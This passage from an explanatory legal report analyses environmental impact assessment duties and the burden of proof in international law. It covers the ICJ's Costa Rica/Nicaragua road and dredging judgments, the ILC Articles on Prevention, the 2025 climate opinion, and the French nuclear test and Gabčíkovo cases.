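In the 2015 cases, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica was building beside it. The two countries broadly agreed that states have a duty to carry out EIAs. In the International Court of Justice's *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the judges extended that duty from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. They also set out the order in which a state must act:

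1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, the state must ascertain whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an EIA.
3. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify the potentially affected state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to determine how to prevent or reduce the risk.

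Suppose a government wants to license a solvent factory a few miles upstream from a neighbouring state's rice fields. Its officials first make a preliminary assessment of what the factory would discharge, how much would reach the fields and whether it harms crops. If they correctly conclude that there is no risk of significant harm, they can license the factory without an environmental impact assessment (EIA) and without telling the neighbour. If they find a risk, they must have an EIA done. If the EIA confirms the risk, they must discuss with the neighbour what to do about it, such as adding filters or moving the discharge pipe.

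The weakness of this sequence is that the state planning the activity takes the first two steps alone. The neighbour may know best which of its fields are vulnerable, but the planning state need not tell it about the factory until an EIA has confirmed the risk. The 1975 river treaty avoids this by giving the first check to CARU.

But a state's conclusion that there is no risk does not bind the Court. In 2015 the judges examined the evidence for themselves and found that the road had carried a risk of significant harm but the dredging had not.

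The Court presented the whole sequence as a matter of due diligence. *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (Donoghue, 2015) also emphasised the customary obligation to exercise due diligence in preventing significant transboundary harm. On this view, the three steps are what a careful government would do anyway: check for risk before building, study any danger it finds, and talk to the people who could be harmed.

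### What counts as a significant risk

The Court did not define "risk" or "significant" when it set out the three steps. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that drafts and codifies rules of international law, had defined both in its Articles on Prevention. The articles are not a treaty, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists none that grew out of them. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the topic as special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only took note of the articles. They still carry some weight, since Uruguay relied on them in *Pulp Mills* and the Court quoted the Commission's commentary in its climate opinion.

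The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". This includes solvent flowing down a river but not a change in interest rates that ruins a neighbour's exporters. An AI agreement would need broader wording to cover harms such as large-scale fraud, which can cross a border without physical damage.

Under Article 2, risk includes both "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The definition depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude. A factory that will probably ruin some of the neighbour's rice every year meets it, and so does a nuclear power station that will almost certainly never have a major accident but would make a neighbouring province uninhabitable if it did. A tiny chance of ruining some rice does not.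 The Commission gave no figures, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is enough.

Harm is significant if it is more than "detectable", but it need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, property, agriculture or the environment, and it must be possible to measure that effect by factual, objective standards. Traces of solvent in irrigation water are only detectable if the rice grows normally, but the harm is significant if the solvent destroys a third of the harvest. The Commission admitted that deciding what counts as significant is partly a value judgement, and that people may come to see a loss they once tolerated as significant.

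This threshold is lower than the Rio Declaration's threshold for precaution, so a state may have to assess a risk that is too mild to call for precautionary measures.

The Commission also treated risk as objective, so that it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A state cannot excuse itself by saying that its officials underestimated the danger. On this test, the Uruguayan foreign minister's view that the ENCE mill would not affect the river could not settle whether there was a risk. The test also protects states, because harm that nobody could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk at the time. States must keep looking for risks after a project begins, since an earthquake can make a safe reservoir dangerous and new research can reveal a weakness in a material.

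Article 7 requires a state to base its decision to authorise an activity on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. The company usually writes the assessment, but the Commission presumed that the state would appoint an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment indicates a risk, Article 8 requires the state to send it to the neighbour with the technical information behind it. The state must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity, but the neighbour has no veto. The Court's three steps do not include a waiting period.

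The Commission considered adding a list of hazardous activities but decided against it. It thought any list would be incomplete and new technology would soon make it out of date. It also thought the risk usually depends on how and where someone carries out the activity. These are sensible reasons, but a list would have spared states many arguments about whether a particular project needs an assessment.

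### The climate opinion

In March 2023, the General Assembly asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. The judges' answer of 23 July 2025 appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). They found relevant obligations in the climate treaties, other environmental treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and customary law. A state that breaches these obligations may have to stop the conduct and make reparation. Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the judges were unanimous on every point of the operative part.

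The Court found that the duty of prevention applies to climate change, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct cross-border harm, such as pollution from a mill. Like the Commission, the Court judged risk by probability and severity together. It said states must assess the cumulative effects of activities that might be insignificant on their own. They must also seek the scientific information they need to judge the danger, although a state without the resources to do so may have an excuse.

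An EIA for a single project is poorly suited to assessing harm from climate change. The emissions from one power station do not measurably change the sea level, so thousands of EIAs could each accurately report no significant effect. The Court responded by treating the EIA for industrial projects as an expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". States may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many types of activity, but they may still have to examine the specific climate effects of an individual project, including its downstream effects.

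The Court also considered it "important" that all states conduct EIAs for particularly significant projects that would add to emissions, using the best available science. This is softer than the "must" it used for the three steps in 2015. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, finds that the passage on general procedures is open to interpretation and might apply to a national decision to reopen bidding for oil and gas exploration, or to strategic assessments of much broader programmes. She also reports that Judges Bhandari and Cleveland read the passage on downstream effects as requiring a government that licenses fossil fuel production to consider the emissions from burning the fuel.

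Brunnée observes that the 2010 and 2015 judgments seemed to find a breach of the duty of prevention only if harm occurred, even when a state had skipped the required procedures. She thinks the 2025 opinion moves away from this, so that failing to assess the risk could itself breach the duty. A complaining state would then need to prove harm only if it wanted compensation.

Brunnée's reading fits the Court's statement in *Pulp Mills* that a state cannot have exercised due diligence without an environmental impact assessment. But in the 2025 opinion the Court called the procedural obligations "distinct" from the substantive ones, and it did not have to decide whether any particular state had breached either. Only a contentious case can show whether the judges will go as far as she suggests.

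### Is the duty empty if each state decides what it requires?

Bhandari (2015), in *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road*, complained that international law offers "almost no guidance" on when a state needs an environmental impact assessment or what the assessment must contain. If each state decides the content itself, a government could claim to have met its duty by having a factory's owner fill in a two-page form. *Pulp Mills* does little to ease this worry, since the Court accepted the company's comparison of sites, left the dispute over river models unresolved and found no duty to consult residents.

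The state's discretion has limits. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice asked whether Uruguay had exercised due diligence in conducting the EIA, so complying with domestic law is not enough. A two-page form would be inadequate for a large pulp mill, because the assessment must reflect the project's size and likely impact. The Commission also left the details to domestic law, but it said the assessment must evaluate possible harm across the border, because otherwise the neighbouring state cannot judge its own exposure. States must also carry out their obligations in good faith, which rules out a study designed to find no harm.

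These limits would probably catch a sham EIA, but they are less useful against a mediocre one, such as an EIA that relies on a crude but defensible model. The complaining state would have to prove that the EIA fell below an unwritten standard.

States can write the standard into a treaty, as they did in the Espoo Convention. It lists activities that may need an EIA, including oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel, and nine items that the EIA documents must contain. The documents must describe the project and its purpose, the environment it is likely to affect, the potential impact and its significance, and measures to keep the damage to a minimum. They must also explain the forecasting methods, assumptions and data, identify gaps in knowledge and uncertainties, and include a non-technical summary and, where appropriate, reasonable alternatives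 and plans for monitoring.

If Argentina and Uruguay had been parties to the convention, Argentina could have checked the mill's EIA against this list. It might still have lost the argument about alternative sites, because the convention requires an EIA to cover alternatives only "where appropriate". The item on gaps in knowledge would probably have helped it more. Argentina could have quoted any statement in the EIA that it was uncertain how effluent would behave when the river flowed backwards. If the EIA had left out a known uncertainty, Argentina could have pointed that out without having to prove which model of the river was right.

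The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, adopted on 19 June 2023, makes EIAs compulsory for activities on the high seas. According to Il Nautilus' *Historic Moment for the Ocean and for Multilateralism* (2026), states must conduct them before they authorise harmful activities. This is stricter than *Pulp Mills*, which required an EIA before the project started.

The agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027, so there has been little time to test the agreement's rules on EIAs. Those rules also do not help a state whose neighbour is building a mill on a shared river. Unless another treaty prescribes the content of the EIA, that state will find it much easier to show that its neighbour carried out no EIA than that it carried out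 a poor one.

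## Why was Costa Rica's road unlawful and Nicaragua's dredging not?

Costa Rica built a road along the San Juan River without an environmental impact assessment (EIA), and Nicaragua dredged the same river without an EIA of the effects on Costa Rica. On 16 December 2015 the International Court of Justice held that only Costa Rica had breached the duty to carry out an EIA, because the road had carried a risk of significant harm across the border and the dredging had not. Neither country proved that the other's project had caused such harm.

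### Two projects on one river

The San Juan River flows from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. Along its lower course the border follows the right bank, so the water belongs to Nicaragua and the land on that bank to Costa Rica. The river splits in two before it reaches the sea. About 90 percent of the water enters Costa Rica's Colorado River, and the rest continues down the Lower San Juan. Each country has a nearby wetland listed under the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty on wetlands of international importance.

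Nicaragua began dredging on 18 October 2010 to make the river easier to navigate. It also dug a channel through land that both countries claimed, and sent soldiers there. Costa Rica sued a month later. Costa Rica started work on the road, Route 1856, that December, according to the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua sued over the road a year after that, and the Court joined the two cases in 2013.

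The judges found unanimously that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging the channel and sending the troops. They treated this separately from the environmental claims, so their findings on the risk from dredging concern only the Lower San Juan.

### An assessment that left no trace

At the hearings, Costa Rica's counsel said that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road, and had concluded that there was no risk of significant harm. Counsel argued that the works were modest, that the road was not a highway and partly followed existing tracks, and that it could add only sediment to the river, which already carried large amounts of it.

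This reasoning was not absurd, and if an official had written it down in 2010, Costa Rica could have defended it as a preliminary assessment. The Court accepted that a state can find out whether its project is risky through such an assessment. But Costa Rica had produced no evidence "that it actually carried out such a preliminary assessment", so the Court gave its counsel's statement no weight.

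Dugard (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, reads this passage as placing the burden of proof on the state that undertakes an activity, which must show that it assessed the risk. This departs little from *Pulp Mills*, because Costa Rica was the party asserting that an assessment had taken place, and the ordinary rule already required it to prove this. It is also practical, since Nicaragua could hardly prove that no Costa Rican official had ever considered the question, while Costa Rica could easily document an assessment it had made. The judges did not prescribe any form for a preliminary assessment, so a short, dated memo might have been enough to show that one existed, though not that its conclusion was right.

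The Court also placed the duty to assess the risk on Costa Rica, as the state pursuing the activity. Costa Rica had to evaluate all the relevant circumstances objectively, and could not wait for Nicaragua to point out the danger.

### How the judges found the risk

The Court then asked whether the road posed a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua "as of the end of 2010", and answered from the evidence. It could have presumed a risk instead, since Costa Rica had nothing to show that the road was safe.

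The road is nearly 160 kilometres long and follows the river for 108.2 kilometres. About half of the riverside stretch is completely new, and about half lies within 100 metres of the bank. Nearly 18 kilometres lie within 50 metres, and in some places the road comes within 5 metres of the river. Much of the route crosses slopes, and almost a quarter of it was to run through former forest, where cleared soil erodes more easily. Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could worsen the erosion. The road also passes through Costa Rica's Ramsar wetland and close to Nicaragua's. The judges considered that this heightened the risk because such places are particularly sensitive.

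The main danger from the road was that a large amount of sediment would wash into the river, damaging its ecology and water quality and changing the shape of its bed. All 16 judges found that Costa Rica had broken international law by not carrying out an EIA.

Almost everything on this list could have come from a map and a construction plan. The judges had several years of later evidence, but they did not need to know how much soil had actually reached the river to assess the risk as it stood in 2010. Nicaragua's experts could not measure erosion on Costa Rican soil, but Nicaragua could still prove the risk easily because anyone could see where the road ran.

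The missing preliminary assessment therefore did not serve as evidence of risk. If Costa Rica had built the same road across flat farmland 50 kilometres from the border, it would still have had no preliminary assessment, but the judges would presumably have found no risk to Nicaragua and no duty to carry out an EIA. The Court found that Costa Rica had breached its obligations by failing to carry out the EIA, and did not treat the missing preliminary assessment as a separate breach. A state that checks nothing may therefore avoid a finding of breach if its project turns out to have been harmless from the start. The Court did not have to settle that point, because the road was risky and Nicaragua had at least studied its dredging.

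### The emergency defence

Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua's occupation of the disputed land had created an emergency, which exempted Costa Rica from the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment. It said the road would give access to police posts and remote communities along the river, and people could use it to leave if fighting broke out. Costa Rica's own law made an exception for emergencies, and it argued that international law either defers to domestic law on this point or contains a similar exception.

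The Court rejected Costa Rica's appeal to domestic law. In *Pulp Mills* it had left the content of an EIA to each state's legislation, but that does not let a state decide whether an EIA is required, because a government could then abolish the duty by statute.

The judges then found that the facts did not support an emergency. The road would take years to complete, and it gave access to only part of the area Costa Rica wanted to be able to evacuate. Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crosses. The dispute over the occupied land was already before the Court, which ordered provisional measures in March 2011. Costa Rica's government declared an emergency only on 21 February 2011, after construction had begun.

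Costa Rica's fears had a basis, since the Court found that Nicaragua had unlawfully stationed troops on Costa Rican territory. But a project lasting several years could probably have begun with some kind of study. The judges left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state from carrying out an EIA, or let it postpone one until the emergency is over. If such an exception exists, the state relying on it will probably have to prove the emergency, because the Court rejected the defence on the ground that Costa Rica "has not shown" one.

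### Studies made after construction began

As a fallback, Costa Rica argued that it had met its duty through later studies. It had produced an environmental management plan in April 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up study in January 2015. The Court held that these came too late. They described the damage from stretches of road that Costa Rica had already built and suggested ways to reduce it, but they did not evaluate the risk of future harm.

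The timing matters because an EIA is supposed to influence how a state designs and carries out a project. According to the *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2015), various firms had built the road in haste, without prior technical planning or proper supervision. Costa Rica had repaired the road's numerous defects only in part or not at all, and some of the repairs were temporary. An EIA in 2010 could have led Costa Rica to move the route back from the bank or install proper drainage before the rains came, but by November 2013 it could only recommend repairs.

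The late studies were still useful as evidence, mostly to Nicaragua. Costa Rica's consultants had tested streams that flow under the road and into the San Juan, and found poorer water quality downstream of the road than upstream. Nicaragua argued that the river itself must therefore be at risk. The Court accepted that the road affected small streams locally, but was not persuaded that the results could be applied to a river that averages nearly 300 metres wide.

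Nicaragua also complained that Costa Rica had neither notified nor consulted it. The Court declined to examine this complaint under general international law, because Costa Rica had not carried out the EIA that would have shown whether consultation was necessary. Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, finds it unclear whether the judges thought the duties to notify and consult arise only after an EIA, or thought the missing EIA had already established a lack of diligence. On the first reading, which she considers more plausible, a state that skips the EIA also avoids a ruling on its failure to consult.

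There is also a practical objection to this sequence. Donoghue pointed out that only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or allow Costa Rica to take them, so Costa Rica could hardly have assessed the effects on the river properly without contacting Nicaragua first. In her view, due diligence may require a state to notify its neighbour before the EIA is complete, and she did not read the judgment as ruling this out.

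### Why the dredging needed no EIA

Costa Rica feared that deepening the Lower San Juan would draw water away from the Colorado River and damage the wetland that depends on it. Nicaragua had studied the dredging's environmental effects in 2006. The study dealt with Nicaragua's own environment, but also concluded that the Colorado would not lose a significant amount of water. Experts for both countries later agreed with that conclusion.

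Costa Rica replied that the 2006 study did not support the conclusion and did not cover the Costa Rican wetland. It relied on an April 2011 report in which a Ramsar Convention advisory mission said that Nicaragua should have studied the risk before it started dredging. Nicaragua dismissed the report as a draft that the convention's secretariat had never finalised.

After examining the reports and the experts' testimony, the Court found in a single paragraph that the dredging programme planned in 2006 did not create a risk of significant harm to the Colorado River or the wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not have to carry out an EIA, and under general international law it did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica either.

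The judges used Nicaragua's 2006 study only as evidence that there was little to assess, so they did not need to accept it as an adequate EIA, and they did not do so. The study was useful evidence because Nicaragua had made the forecast four years before it began dredging, and Costa Rica's expert later confirmed it. Costa Rica had no such document for its road.

Costa Rica also failed to prove that the dredging had harmed it. Nicaragua estimated that the work had diverted less than 2 percent of the water flowing into the Colorado, and Costa Rica did not suggest a higher figure. The Colorado's flow had dropped significantly between January 2011 and October 2014, but there had been relatively little rain in those years, and the Court found no proven link to the dredging. During the hearings Nicaragua promised to carry out a new study that covered the risk to Costa Rica before substantially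 expanding the programme.

### Two percent of the river's sediment

Nicaragua won its claim about the missing EIA. It still had to prove that the road had caused it significant harm. Both sides agreed that soil from the road was washing into the San Juan, but their experts disagreed about how much.

Costa Rica estimated the amount at about 75,000 tonnes a year, and said that even this was too high because it ignored recent repairs. Nicaragua's estimate was 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes. Costa Rica put the total sediment in the river at 12,678,000 tonnes a year, using measurements from the Colorado, while an expert for Nicaragua put it at roughly 13,700,000 tonnes. These figures give the following shares:

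| Estimate of sediment from the road | Share of 12,678,000 tonnes | Share of 13,700,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 tonnes (Costa Rica) | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 190,000 tonnes (Nicaragua, low) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 250,000 tonnes (Nicaragua, high) | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The Court took the highest estimate of the road's share of the river's sediment, 2 percent, and held that it could not infer significant harm from that, especially since the river's sediment varies so much naturally. Nicaragua's claim therefore failed even on its own estimate. This was a sensible way to avoid choosing between the two sides' experts, who disagreed about which areas were eroding and how fast. Unlike in *Pulp Mills*, some of the experts testified as expert witnesses, but the judges saw no need to examine the science behind the estimates in detail.

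An annual average does not show how much sediment the road adds during a storm. Nicaragua argued that a hurricane or tropical storm would increase the road's contribution at least tenfold, which Costa Rica said overstated the effect. A storm would presumably also wash more soil into the river from elsewhere, so the road's share would not necessarily rise by the same factor.

Nicaragua argued that the San Juan was already overloaded with sediment, so even a small addition must do damage. But nobody had set a maximum for sediment in the river, and Nicaragua had not shown that the road pushed it past some critical level. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, the judges could compare many of the pollutants with official limits.

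Nicaragua also argued, citing the International Law Commission's commentary, that any measurable harmful effect is significant. The Court rejected this argument, which left out the commentary's other requirement of a real detrimental effect.

### The measurements Nicaragua did not take

Costa Rica pointed out that Nicaragua, which controls the river, could have sampled the water to measure the road's effect on it. The only measurements before the Court came from two reports by INETER, a Nicaraguan government institute that had tested the river in 2011, before most of the road existed, and again in 2012, during construction. The results showed that sediment levels varied and that tributaries were major sources of sediment, but no significant effect from the road, even along its steepest stretch.

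Nicaragua answered that sampling would not have helped, because nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road. This answer has some merit, because a proper EIA would normally have recorded the river's condition before work began, so Costa Rica's breach may have contributed to the gap in the evidence. The Court did not discuss that possibility.

However, Costa Rica needed Nicaragua's permission to sample the river, while Nicaragua could sample it without asking. As Costa Rica argued, Nicaragua could also have compared the water upstream and downstream of the works without knowing the earlier levels. Because Nicaragua controlled the river, it would have been hard to hold the lack of river data against Costa Rica. On land, by contrast, Nicaragua was at a disadvantage because its experts could not measure the eroding areas directly and had to estimate them. The Court largely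 removed this disadvantage by using Nicaragua's highest figure.

The same lack of data undermined Nicaragua's more specific claims. Nicaragua said that sediment from the road was settling on the bed of the Lower San Juan and forcing it to dredge more. According to Guillaume, Nicaragua calculated that 7,600 tonnes of coarse sediment from the road reached that branch each year, while Costa Rica calculated 750 to 1,500 tonnes. The Court again did not choose between the estimates. It had no evidence that soil from the road was more likely to settle than other sediment, so the road could account for at most 2 percent of what Nicaragua dredged. Nicaragua had also begun dredging before Costa Rica started building.

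Nicaragua showed photographs of sediment deltas along the Costa Rican bank and described eight of them as "huge". Satellite images showed that at least two were older than the road. An expert sampled 16 deltas and found fewer small invertebrates on the Costa Rican side of the river than on the other. The judges thought this was hard to attribute to the road alone, because the two banks differed in other ways, such as nutrient levels. Nobody had studied whether the river's fish were vulnerable to extra sediment.

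By the time of the hearings, Nicaragua had shifted part of its case from actual harm to the risk of harm. The risk was enough to show that Costa Rica should have carried out an EIA, but not that it had breached its duty to prevent harm. Nicaragua also suggested that the Court appoint an expert or a committee to establish the extent and causes of the harm. The judges saw no need to consider this suggestion, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Their reasoning is somewhat circular, since an independent expert might have found the missing evidence.

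Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had chosen as its judge ad hoc, agreed with the outcome "with a certain amount of hesitation". He thought Nicaragua had proved some harm but had not proved that it was significant.

### Did the Court judge the dredging with hindsight?

Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen, agreed with the majority about the road but not about the dredging. He argued that the judges had looked at the road as it appeared when Costa Rica planned it, but had cleared the dredging because of what they knew in 2015, which he called a "backward looking approach". If later evidence can excuse a state, the state has less reason to assess the risk beforehand.

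Suppose a government licenses the solvent factory without studying the danger, and five years later the neighbour's rice is still healthy. Under the reasoning the Court applied to the road, the healthy rice would not help the government. The judges would ask what a careful official could have seen when the government issued the licence, and a factory full of solvent just upstream from rice fields is an obvious risk. If they judged by the outcome instead, the government would escape by luck, and the duty to assess would matter only where harm had occurred, when it is least useful.

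Dugard supported his objection mainly with evidence about Costa Rica's wetland. He found nothing about it in Nicaragua's 2006 study, the ministry's instructions for the study or the project's design documents. In a 2011 report, the Ramsar mission had warned that any change the dredging made to the river's flow would alter the wetlands of both countries. Nicaragua had not shown the report to one of its main experts, who struggled when Costa Rica's lawyers questioned him about it.

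Nicaragua had also scaled back its plans after 2006. Costa Rica's main expert, Colin Thorne, first described the risks as serious. By 2015 he accepted that the smaller programme would probably do less damage, but warned that expanding it to meet its original aim would have adverse effects. Dugard concluded that Thorne's milder testimony in 2015 could not show that the larger plan of 2006 had been safe. In its press release, the Court described the programme as "of a limited scope", without saying whether it meant the original plan or the reduced one.

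The majority's decision can reasonably be defended. The Court said it was judging the programme "planned in 2006", and it had a forecast from that year. It also treated the danger to the wetland mainly as a consequence of the Colorado losing water, so if the river was not going to lose much, the wetland was not in danger from that cause. Dugard conceded that the dredging posed a smaller and less obvious risk than the road.

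This reply is incomplete because Thorne had also warned that dredging could stir up sediment, reduce water quality and destroy life on the riverbed, and the Court did not address these effects in its single paragraph. The judges also did not mention that the wetland was on the Ramsar list, although they had counted such listings against Costa Rica when considering the road. Dugard's criticism of their reasoning is therefore convincing, but it does not establish that the dredging was risky enough to require an EIA.

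Judges can use later evidence without relying on hindsight if it helps show what the risk was at the time. For example, an expert in 2015 could explain how much water a channel of the depth planned in 2006 would have drawn from the Colorado. Nicaragua dredged less than it had planned, so the absence of harm is much weaker evidence of the risk the plan posed. The Court did not explain which kind of evidence had persuaded it.

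Dugard added that Nicaragua had prevented Costa Rica from measuring the river's flow, and had either not measured it or not disclosed the results. He thought the Court should therefore have let Costa Rica rely more freely on inference, as it had allowed in *Corfu Channel*. The majority did not respond to this argument. In both disputes, the lack of river data counted against the state trying to prove its case, which was Nicaragua on the road and Costa Rica on the dredging.

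### Is an EIA a separate duty or part of taking care?

Dugard blamed the hindsight problem partly on deriving the duty to carry out an EIA from due diligence. If a state only has to take care to prevent harm, it can argue that it must have taken enough care because no harm occurred. He therefore regarded the EIA as a separate duty that a state must perform when it plans a project.

Donoghue was not confident that enough states had accepted a specific duty to carry out EIAs, but her approach also avoids judging a state in hindsight. She argued that due diligence applies to every phase of a project, including planning, so a state that plans carelessly can be in breach even if no harm follows. Where there is a risk of significant harm, she wrote, a state "would be hard pressed to explain" going ahead without assessing it first. Under either approach, the judges must ask what the state should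 have done at the planning stage, and Costa Rica is in breach.

The difference could matter in a closer case. Owada (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Owada*, considered an EIA an important element of due diligence, but not necessarily an indispensable obligation in itself. Suppose the factory's government never carries out an EIA, but asks the neighbour's scientists for advice, moves the discharge pipe and installs the filters they recommend. Under Owada's approach, it could argue that it had taken enough care. Under Dugard's, the missing EIA would be a breach if the factory still posed a risk of significant harm.

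## Has any court or treaty let precaution move the burden?

Neither the International Court of Justice nor the law of the sea tribunal has held that precaution reverses the burden of proof. Individual judges have argued for a reversal, most forcefully in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests. States have gone further than the courts. For a few activities, such as dumping waste at sea, they have agreed in advance that whoever wants to act must first show that the activity is safe.

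### New Zealand goes back to the Court

New Zealand sued France in 1973 over French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France announced that it would stop atmospheric testing. In 1974 the Court held that this promise was binding and that the Court therefore had nothing left to decide. But paragraph 63 of its judgment allowed New Zealand to request "an examination of the situation" if something later affected the basis of the judgment.

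France moved its tests underground, into deep shafts in the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. On 13 June 1995 it announced a final series of eight tests. New Zealand returned to the Court on 21 August, and France carried out a test on 5 September, six days before the hearings opened.

The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) sets out New Zealand's argument that France had to carry out an environmental impact assessment before testing. New Zealand also argued that precaution places the burden of proof on a state that wants to do something potentially damaging, so France had to show in advance that the tests would cause no contamination. On this argument, New Zealand would only have to make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed unless the other side answers it.

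New Zealand combined the two demands by asking the Court to declare that the tests would violate its rights unless an EIA established that they would not contaminate the sea. An ordinary duty to carry out an EIA requires a state to study the danger, but the state may go ahead even if the study leaves some questions unresolved. Under New Zealand's version, an unresolved question about contamination would have been enough to stop the tests.

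Don MacKay presented New Zealand's argument about precaution. Another of its counsel, Kenneth Keith, defended the majority's handling of the evidence in *Pulp Mills* 15 years later, when he was a judge.

France maintained that the tests were safe, but it mainly argued that the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests and was closed. The judges accepted that argument and dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3, according to a summary by the International Court of Justice. They did not rule on precaution, so the order does not support or oppose reversing the burden of proof.

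### Two judges who wanted to hear the case

Judge Weeramantry wrote the fullest defence of reversing the burden of proof in his dissent, published with the order (International Court of Justice, 1995). He began by observing that a state complaining of irreversible damage may struggle to prove it because the other state holds most of the information. He argued that the law cannot protect the environment without a principle that addresses this difficulty, and he considered precaution to be that principle.

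France did control the evidence. It had allowed three limited scientific visits to Mururoa, in 1982, 1983 and 1987, and none to Fangataufa, where it had set off its larger explosions. But the Rio Declaration concerns facts that science has not yet established, while Weeramantry was worried about facts that France knew or could easily find out and New Zealand could not. A duty to hand over the data would address his concern more directly than reversing the burden of proof.

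Weeramantry then described two ways to approach the evidence. The Court could leave the burden on New Zealand and ask whether it had made a prima facie case. Or it could require France, as the party threatening the damage, to prove that the tests were safe, and treat New Zealand's claim as prima facie established if France failed. He called the second approach "sufficiently well established in international law for the Court to act upon it". He used the first because he thought New Zealand could succeed under it anyway, so his conclusion did not depend on reversing the burden.

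The evidence he relied on was worrying but incomplete. Scientists from New Zealand, Australia and Papua New Guinea reported that the tests had cracked Mururoa's limestone, that more than a square kilometre of the atoll's surface had sunk by about a metre, and that underwater landslides had stripped protective rock from its rim. A team led by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau thought radioactive material could leak out within 100 to 300 years. France answered with radioactivity measurements of 262 micrograys a year on Mururoa, compared with 900 in New Zealand.

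Those measurements were reassuring about what had already escaped. Weeramantry thought the main question was whether the atoll could hold the waste in the future, since some of it would stay dangerous for tens of thousands of years. He found that New Zealand had made a prima facie case, which France could still rebut with scientific evidence.

Elsewhere in the same dissent, he gave a milder version of the reversal. When a state introduces radioactive waste into the sea, he wrote, the burden shifts to that state once the danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". Suppose the farmer's state fears a new solvent from the factory across the border. Under the milder version, it must first produce evidence such as the two small studies that point to lasting soil damage. Under the stronger version, it need only complain of a threat, and the factory's state must prove the solvent safe.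 The milder version would filter out invented fears, but it would still be a true reversal, because the factory's state would lose if the judges were undecided.

New Zealand had appointed Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister, as judge ad hoc. His dissent (International Court of Justice, 1995) recorded New Zealand's argument for reversing the burden of proof but did not adopt it. France had not addressed the point, and Palmer thought it would be wrong to decide it at that stage. He said only that precaution "may now be a principle of customary international law".

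Palmer preferred to weigh costs and benefits, as courts in some common law countries do in negligence cases. He considered how serious and how probable the harm was, how useful the tests were, and the cost of averting the risk. He thought that contamination would be serious and the risk significant, that eight more tests could not be worth much after so many earlier ones, and that an EIA would be cheap. He therefore found a prima facie case for reopening the dispute.

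This method takes precaution seriously without moving the burden of proof. However, Palmer underestimated how much it could require of France. He described an EIA that "demonstrates that the proposed tests will not result in nuclear contamination". Carrying out a study would have been easy, but if France could not demonstrate that, it would have had to give up the whole test series to comply.

### Hungary's unfinished dam

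The Court came closer to the subject two years later, in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams and power plants on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work, and later abandoned it, because it feared harm to Budapest's drinking water and to the wildlife of the Szigetköz, a plain beside the river.

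Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation only if the breach was its sole means of protecting an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but not that there had been such a peril in 1989. Hungary's uncertainties, however serious, could not by themselves establish one. A danger in the distant future could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable.

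The judges thought most of the dangers Hungary described were long-term and uncertain. Gravel extraction had already deepened the riverbed near Budapest before 1980, so the project was not the only cause of that problem. Hungary could also have responded in other ways, such as putting gravel back into the river or treating the drinking water, though treatment would have cost more. The Court therefore saw no need to decide which side's scientists were right.

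The Court also relied on a June 1989 report by a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The committee had said that a trustworthy forecast of the ecological effects would require at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The judges inferred from this that nobody had yet identified a definite peril. Someone who favours precaution would draw the opposite conclusion, because the dam would have been standing for at least five years before the measurements were available.

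The judgment is weak evidence on whether precaution can reverse the burden of proof, because Hungary wanted to be excused for breaking a treaty, whereas New Zealand wanted to stop another state from starting something. Under the ordinary rule, a state that relies on an excuse must prove it. There is good reason to make Hungary's excuse hard to prove, because otherwise a government could escape an inconvenient treaty by raising a scientific doubt.

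The Court was more receptive to environmental concerns when it considered future conduct. It held that states must take new environmental norms into account even when they continue activities they have already begun, and it told the two countries to look afresh at the effects of the Gabčíkovo power plant. It did not say which country would have to prove what those effects were.

### "Prudence and caution" at the law of the sea tribunal

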